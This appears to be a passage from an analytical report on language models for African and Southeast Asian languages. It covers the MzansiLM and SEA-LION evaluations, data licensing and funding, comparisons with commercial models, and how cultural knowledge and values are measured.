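After training to turn structured facts into isiXhosa sentences, MzansiLM scored 20.7 on BLEU at that task, against 8.9 for Aya, a model about a hundred times its size. The score covers only that task, so African Business' *Not lost in translation* is too generous in presenting it as better isiXhosa writing in general. MzansiLM stayed near chance on reading comprehension and reasoning. Lombard told the magazine, "It is not a chatbot," and described it as something for developers to adapt. allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo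 Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026) reported that Vambo AI, another South African company, released MORENA in October 2026. The open-weight model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained from scratch for 12 African languages, English and French.

### Who may use the data, and who pays

Rajab and colleagues wrote a new licence, Esethu, for the isiXhosa recordings. Anyone may use them for research and other non-commercial purposes. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the licence waives for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. An American-owned company registered and headquartered in Nairobi would therefore seem to be exempt from the fee.

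All the proceeds must fund more data, in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language. Foreign companies' fees are meant to pay speakers and transcribers, whose work would then attract more customers. Rajab and colleagues project that the dataset could grow from 10 hours to 893 in a year.

That projection doesn't follow from the assumptions they give. They assume monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the first ten hours cost to make and grows by 20% each quarter. A year's revenue would then be 3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728), or about 16% of the original cost, which would pay for less than two more hours at the same price per hour. Rajab and colleagues may have assumed far cheaper recording or many more customers, but they report no sales, so it's unclear whether the licence can raise much money.

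### Foreign money and open data

One objection to this work is that American funders pay for much of it. Besides the LINGUA Africa grants, the Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million for African Next Voices, a collection of 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, according to African Business. Marivate, who criticises extractive research, acknowledges gifts from Nvidia, Google.org, OpenAI and Meta. The LINGUA Africa grants include credits for Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so they also bring African developers onto the funders' platforms. None of this shows that the funders control the results, though they could stop funding the work.

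The Hub partly agrees with the objection. In Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, it argues that partnerships must "move beyond the funder-recipient model" and that Africans need independent infrastructure. It wants the value of the data to go mainly to Africans, and it wants contributors to get fair pay, an explanation of consent in a language they understand, and a guarantee that their data will be used only for the purposes they agreed to.

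That guarantee is hard to reconcile with open data. LINGUA Africa exists to create open language resources, and if a dataset's licence allows any use, Google or OpenAI can train on it too. The next Gemini may then be better at Hausa, which is good news for people who complain that Western models handle the language poorly. But those who want Hausa speakers to own the technology could see this as giving away the one thing the companies lacked. Google is also gathering such data itself, and in February 2026 it released WAXAL, an open dataset for 21 African languages.

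Rajab and colleagues reply that an open licence gives everyone permission to use the data, but some have far more means to use it. A foreign company with its own data centres can do far more with ten hours of isiXhosa speech than a start-up in Lagos can. Their answer is to charge the foreign company but not the start-up, which seems fair if the licence holder can enforce it. Enforcement may be difficult, because a breach would be hard to detect when a developer keeps its training data secret.

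Restrictions can also hurt African developers. Tonja and colleagues assembled both of InkubaLM's datasets from open sources, and Lombard says that much of MzansiLM's progress depended on earlier open research. Nobody outside the project could use the Oshindonga sentences while they were unreleased. Esethu keeps research use free to avoid this problem, but a foreign charity might still have to pay to use the recordings in a paid service.

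MzansiLM shows that local funding can work on a small scale. South Africa's National Research Foundation and a programme it runs with the telecoms company Telkom supported the research, and the team used the university's computers. Training took 27 hours on four Nvidia processors. A larger model would cost much more. Lombard and colleagues found that, among models of the same general design, only those with about 70 billion parameters did substantially better on reasoning in South Africa's African languages.

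## What tests show about language skill and values

Tests can measure how well a model handles a language and, less reliably, which values its answers express. The evidence on language is much stronger than the evidence on values. Tests cannot measure dependence on foreign suppliers, which is a matter of ownership and supply.

### SEA-HELM and SEA-LION's scores

AI Singapore's test suite, SEA-HELM, covers Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Its developers avoid machine translation because translated questions often read unnaturally and keep the assumptions of the English original. Where they can, they use text originally written in each language, and otherwise they work with native speakers to translate and adapt material. The instructions to the model are also in the local language.

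SEA-HELM adjusts scores for random guessing. Guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right, so a model at that level scores 0. A model that gets 70% right scores 60, because it gained 45 of the 75 percentage points available above chance. AI Singapore runs each model eight times and averages the results because answers vary from run to run. All languages have equal weight in the overall score (Ngui 2025, *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard*), so Burmese counts as much as Indonesian despite having far fewer speakers.

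The table shows AI Singapore's results from September 2026 for SEA-LION v4.8 and the two Nvidia models on which it is built.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | SEA-LION v4.8 (120 billion) | Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion) | SEA-LION v4.8 (30 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 | 3.23 | 10.61 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 | 22.50 | 33.14 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 | 62.90 | 62.60 |
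| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 | 60.72 | 64.86 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 | 55.53 | 61.82 |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 | 58.00 | 62.09 |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 | 65.36 | 65.87 |
| Overall | 49.30 | 63.44 | 46.89 | 51.57 |

The larger model gained 14 points overall, and Tamil and Burmese account for more than 60% of that. It gained only 2 points in Indonesian, where Nvidia's model was already good. The smaller model improved less, and its Thai score fell very slightly. AI Singapore also compared it with another 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which scored 46.06 overall.

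AI Singapore built both SEA-LION and the test used to score it. The scores may well be accurate, but a developer who knows how a test is scored can easily choose training data that suit it, even without meaning to. The published comparison also includes only Nvidia's models. It shows that the extra training helped, but not whether SEA-LION would serve a Thai speaker better than Gemini or ChatGPT.

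### Comparisons with the commercial models

*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with SEA-LION in 12 languages. The paper tested the 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION v4, which is built on Google's Gemma 3, rather than the newer v4.8. Professional translators put existing tests into the languages that lacked them. The table gives results for the eight languages the paper classes as low-resource, including Burmese, Javanese, Khmer and Lao.

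| Task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | SEA-LION v4 | Gemma 3 (its base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 96.4 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| Science questions (% correct) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 81.7 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| One-sentence summaries | 36.2 | 34.0 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| Translation from English (lower is better) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

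The commercial models beat SEA-LION on every task, except that GPT-5.6 Luna did worse at finding answers in a passage, largely because it paraphrased when it was told to copy the exact words. The gap was smaller in Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino, where SEA-LION averaged 92.7% in mathematics and Gemini 96.5%.

SEA-LION v4 also scored almost the same as Gemma 3, despite further training. That is understandable in languages like Indonesian, which Gemma 3 already handled well, but disappointing in less common languages.

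Han and colleagues' jobs at Google Research probably don't explain SEA-LION's deficit. Google's model came first, but Anthropic's model was close behind and OpenAI's tied with it in translation. A better objection is that the questions are translations, mostly from English, so they test general skills more than familiarity with local life.

AI Singapore's own researchers found a similar gap in Burmese. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 3,920 items, assembled with native speakers, that includes questions about short texts, translation and hate-speech detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72 and GPT-5 scored 66. Of two mid-sized SEA-LION v4 models, the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 50, compared with 45 for its base model, and the one built on Gemma 3 scored 47, slightly below its base model's 48. These scores can't be compared with v4.8's score of 31,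 which came from a different mix of tasks.

Commercial models are also improving quickly. On the same Burmese test, OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 52, and GPT-5, released nine months later, scored 66. The complaint that Western models answer Indonesian or Thai questions with English gibberish was fair about Llama 2 but is out of date for the leading commercial models.

Some models still misread words in less widely spoken languages. In Han and colleagues' mathematics problems, "lawas" means "week" in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, but some models read it as "body", its meaning in the more widely spoken Cebuano, and started reasoning about health. Most models also did better on science questions when told to reason in English, especially in low-resource languages. Lao speakers may have to pay more because GPT-5's tokenizer uses nearly seven times as many tokens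 for Lao as for English.

### African languages

The case that language models serve local speakers poorly is much stronger in Africa. In *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 large and small models and found that together they supported 41 African languages, about 2% of the continent's languages. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were covered consistently. The models handled the Latin, Arabic and Ge'ez scripts but none of the 20 others in active use. These counts don't measure how well the models handle the languages they support.

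The Sahara leaderboard, run by the University of British Columbia research group UBC NLP, gives some idea of quality by averaging four scores for each model. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 56, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52 and GPT-5 with 50. Even Gemini 3 Pro does very badly on part of the test, with scores ranging from 18 to 79.

Open-weight models, which African developers could adapt, do far worse. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scores 28, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scores 27. Newer models aren't always better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 37, while its predecessor scores 41. The leaderboard includes no model from Lelapa AI, so it can't show whether a locally built model would do better.

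Some evidence suggests that a small specialised model can compete in translation. In *The African Languages Lab*, Issaka, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to translate from English into African languages. They tested it in 31 languages and compared it with Google Translate in the 22 that both covered. They used chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its short sequences of characters and words match a human translation.

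The small model scored higher than Google Translate in six languages, including Yoruba (31 against 21) and Twi (47 against 31). It scored lower in the other 16, sometimes by a wide margin, as in Kinyarwanda (25 against 70). Across all 22 languages, the small model averaged 36 and Google Translate averaged 44.

Issaka and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a shortage of data, not the size of models. Their results clearly show that data help, since training improved the model in nearly every language. But they trained only one size of model, so they couldn't see what a larger one would have done with the same data. The amount of text also doesn't neatly explain where the model beat Google Translate. It won in Twi, with only 86 million tokens in their collection, but clearly lost in Igbo, with 433 million. Google's Gemini, a separate product, might have been harder to beat.

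### Knowing a culture

A model can answer questions about a culture correctly without reflecting that culture's values. Most of the "cultural" tests in SEA-HELM measure knowledge. The main one is SEA-NLI (Chomphooyod, Ngui et al., 2026), in which the model must decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence is that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the second is that Dan bought a bedding item. Recognizing the contradiction requires knowing that Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

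SEA-NLI has 2,160 such items about eight countries, each in English and a local language. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted them from Wikipedia topics, and 27 native speakers checked them and changed about 9% of the answers. On the 717 hardest items in local languages, the 32-billion-parameter SEA-LION v4 scored 81.9, level with Gemini 3 Flash (81.8) and ahead of GPT-5.4 (78.7). SEA-LION did much better against commercial models here than in the language tests. However, most of that performance comes from its base model, Alibaba's Qwen 3, which already scored 79.5.

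Testing each item in two languages helps separate gaps in regional knowledge from poor language skill. GPT-5.4 failed about 9% of items in both languages and about 5% only in the local one, so its mistakes came more often from gaps in knowledge than from poor language skill.

KALAHI, a test for Filipino, comes closer to testing values. According to Ngui, it has 150 handwritten prompts about situations that Filipinos might plausibly face. The model has to pick the response that suits the culture. In the latest SEA-HELM, it must write its own response, which another language model grades. But a model could know what a Filipino would consider fitting and still give different advice when nobody mentions the Philippines.

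The 120-billion-parameter SEA-LION v4.8 scored higher than its base model in SEA-HELM's cultural category in all seven languages, rising from 49 to 68 in Indonesian and from 0 to 38 in Burmese. The 30-billion-parameter version had mixed results. It scored lower than its base model in Thai, falling from 51 to 49, and in Tamil, falling from 10 to 3, and it stayed at zero in Burmese.

Nvidia's unadapted Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did better than either version in two languages, scoring 66 in Thai and 63 in Vietnamese, against 62 and 51 for the larger SEA-LION. Regional training seems to add cultural knowledge overall, but a general model from California can sometimes have more.

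### Whose values the models express

Researchers usually study values in language models by comparing the models' answers with people's survey answers. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about matters such as religion, family, trust and authority. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such answers to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise tolerance and personal choice. Researchers can place a model on the same map by asking it the same questions.

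These studies mostly find a Western lean. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an influential study by Tao and colleagues, which found that five of OpenAI's GPT models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places the answers of a model's imagined "typical person" among those of Catholic European countries. These results don't support the specifically West Coast lean that Teo alleged.

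Newer models lean the same way on personal dilemmas. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and models from Anthropic and Google with ten dilemmas across ten countries, and compared 840 answers with the World Values Survey. The advice was more individualist than local opinion by an average of 0.76 points, with the largest gap, 1.85 points, in Nigeria. The gap was widest on marriage and gender roles, but it reversed on authority at work. For Japan, the models were less individualist than the Japanese, which suggests they were repeating an old stereotype.

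Prompting in the local language did not reliably help. It made Claude's answers less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no effect on GPT-5.4's. Naming the user's country affected all three much more. In Tao and colleagues' study, this brought later GPT models closer to local opinion for 71–81% of countries, though some Western bias remained. A user in Lagos could reduce the problem by mentioning Nigeria, but few people would think to do that when asking for marriage advice.

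Local training may not fix it either. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed models from America, Europe and China on the map, and all of them landed on the self-expression side. It also tested AceGPT, an Arabic model that Saudi and Chinese researchers adapted from Llama 2, much as AI Singapore adapts its base models. AceGPT was less Western than the other models, but it landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country close by. This is only a hint of what the same test might show for SEA-LION or Sahabat-AI, because AceGPT is one small model and placing it on the map took some generous interpretation of its answers.

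*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* suggests that the Western lean may come less from the training data than from the test, which consists of ten questions in English. The study of dilemmas weakens that explanation because it used different questions in seven languages and still found a lean towards individualism.

Another problem with the method, according to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), is that such studies treat each question separately. People's answers are often correlated. For example, someone who says religion is very important is more likely to disapprove of divorce. A model could match a country's average on both questions while combining the answers in ways that few people there would.

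The tests also cover countries and languages unevenly. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 survey questions, but none of its 13 countries is in Southeast Asia, and it questions the models about Kenya only in English.

### Local values and official narratives

Bhatia worries that government-backed models will favour official versions of history, and removing Western bias would not settle that worry. The Carnegie Endowment similarly asks whether localised models preserve the region's nuances.

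A model could omit dissent without anyone intending it. Where a government restricts the press, published text in the national language contains less criticism than people voice in private, and a model trained on that text would learn the same imbalance. Official text is also convenient when little other text exists. Lelapa AI used a government magazine as the script for its isiXhosa recordings. This hardly matters for speech recognition, but training a chatbot on such text could affect its answers about politics.

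Teo replied that AI Singapore wants to restore some balance, but there is little evidence on whether its models do so. SEA-LION's answer about Suharto is a single example, and SEA-HELM has no category for political balance.

The closest it comes is a safety category, which includes a test of whether models recognise culturally inappropriate requests and answers. The larger v4.8 model scored higher than its base model in this category in five languages, but lower in Indonesian (down from 55 to 49) and Filipino (down from 45 to 42). Even a high score might not be reassuring on this point, because a model that declined to discuss the monarchy in Thai could count as culturally appropriate while still leaving out dissent.

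A better test would be fairly easy to run, because SEA-LION and its base models are open-weight. Researchers could ask each model, in Indonesian and in English, about events such as the mass killings of 1965–66, and have Indonesian historians of differing views identify what the answers leave out. If SEA-LION left out more than its base model, the regional training would be the likely cause.

Surveys are a poor guide here because a model can match a country's average opinion while leaving out dissenting views. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that models' answers vary much less than those of real respondents, even when the prompt names a country. If 70% of Indonesians held one view and 30% another, a model that always gave the majority's answer would seem to represent Indonesians well in a survey comparison, but it would never express the minority's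 view.
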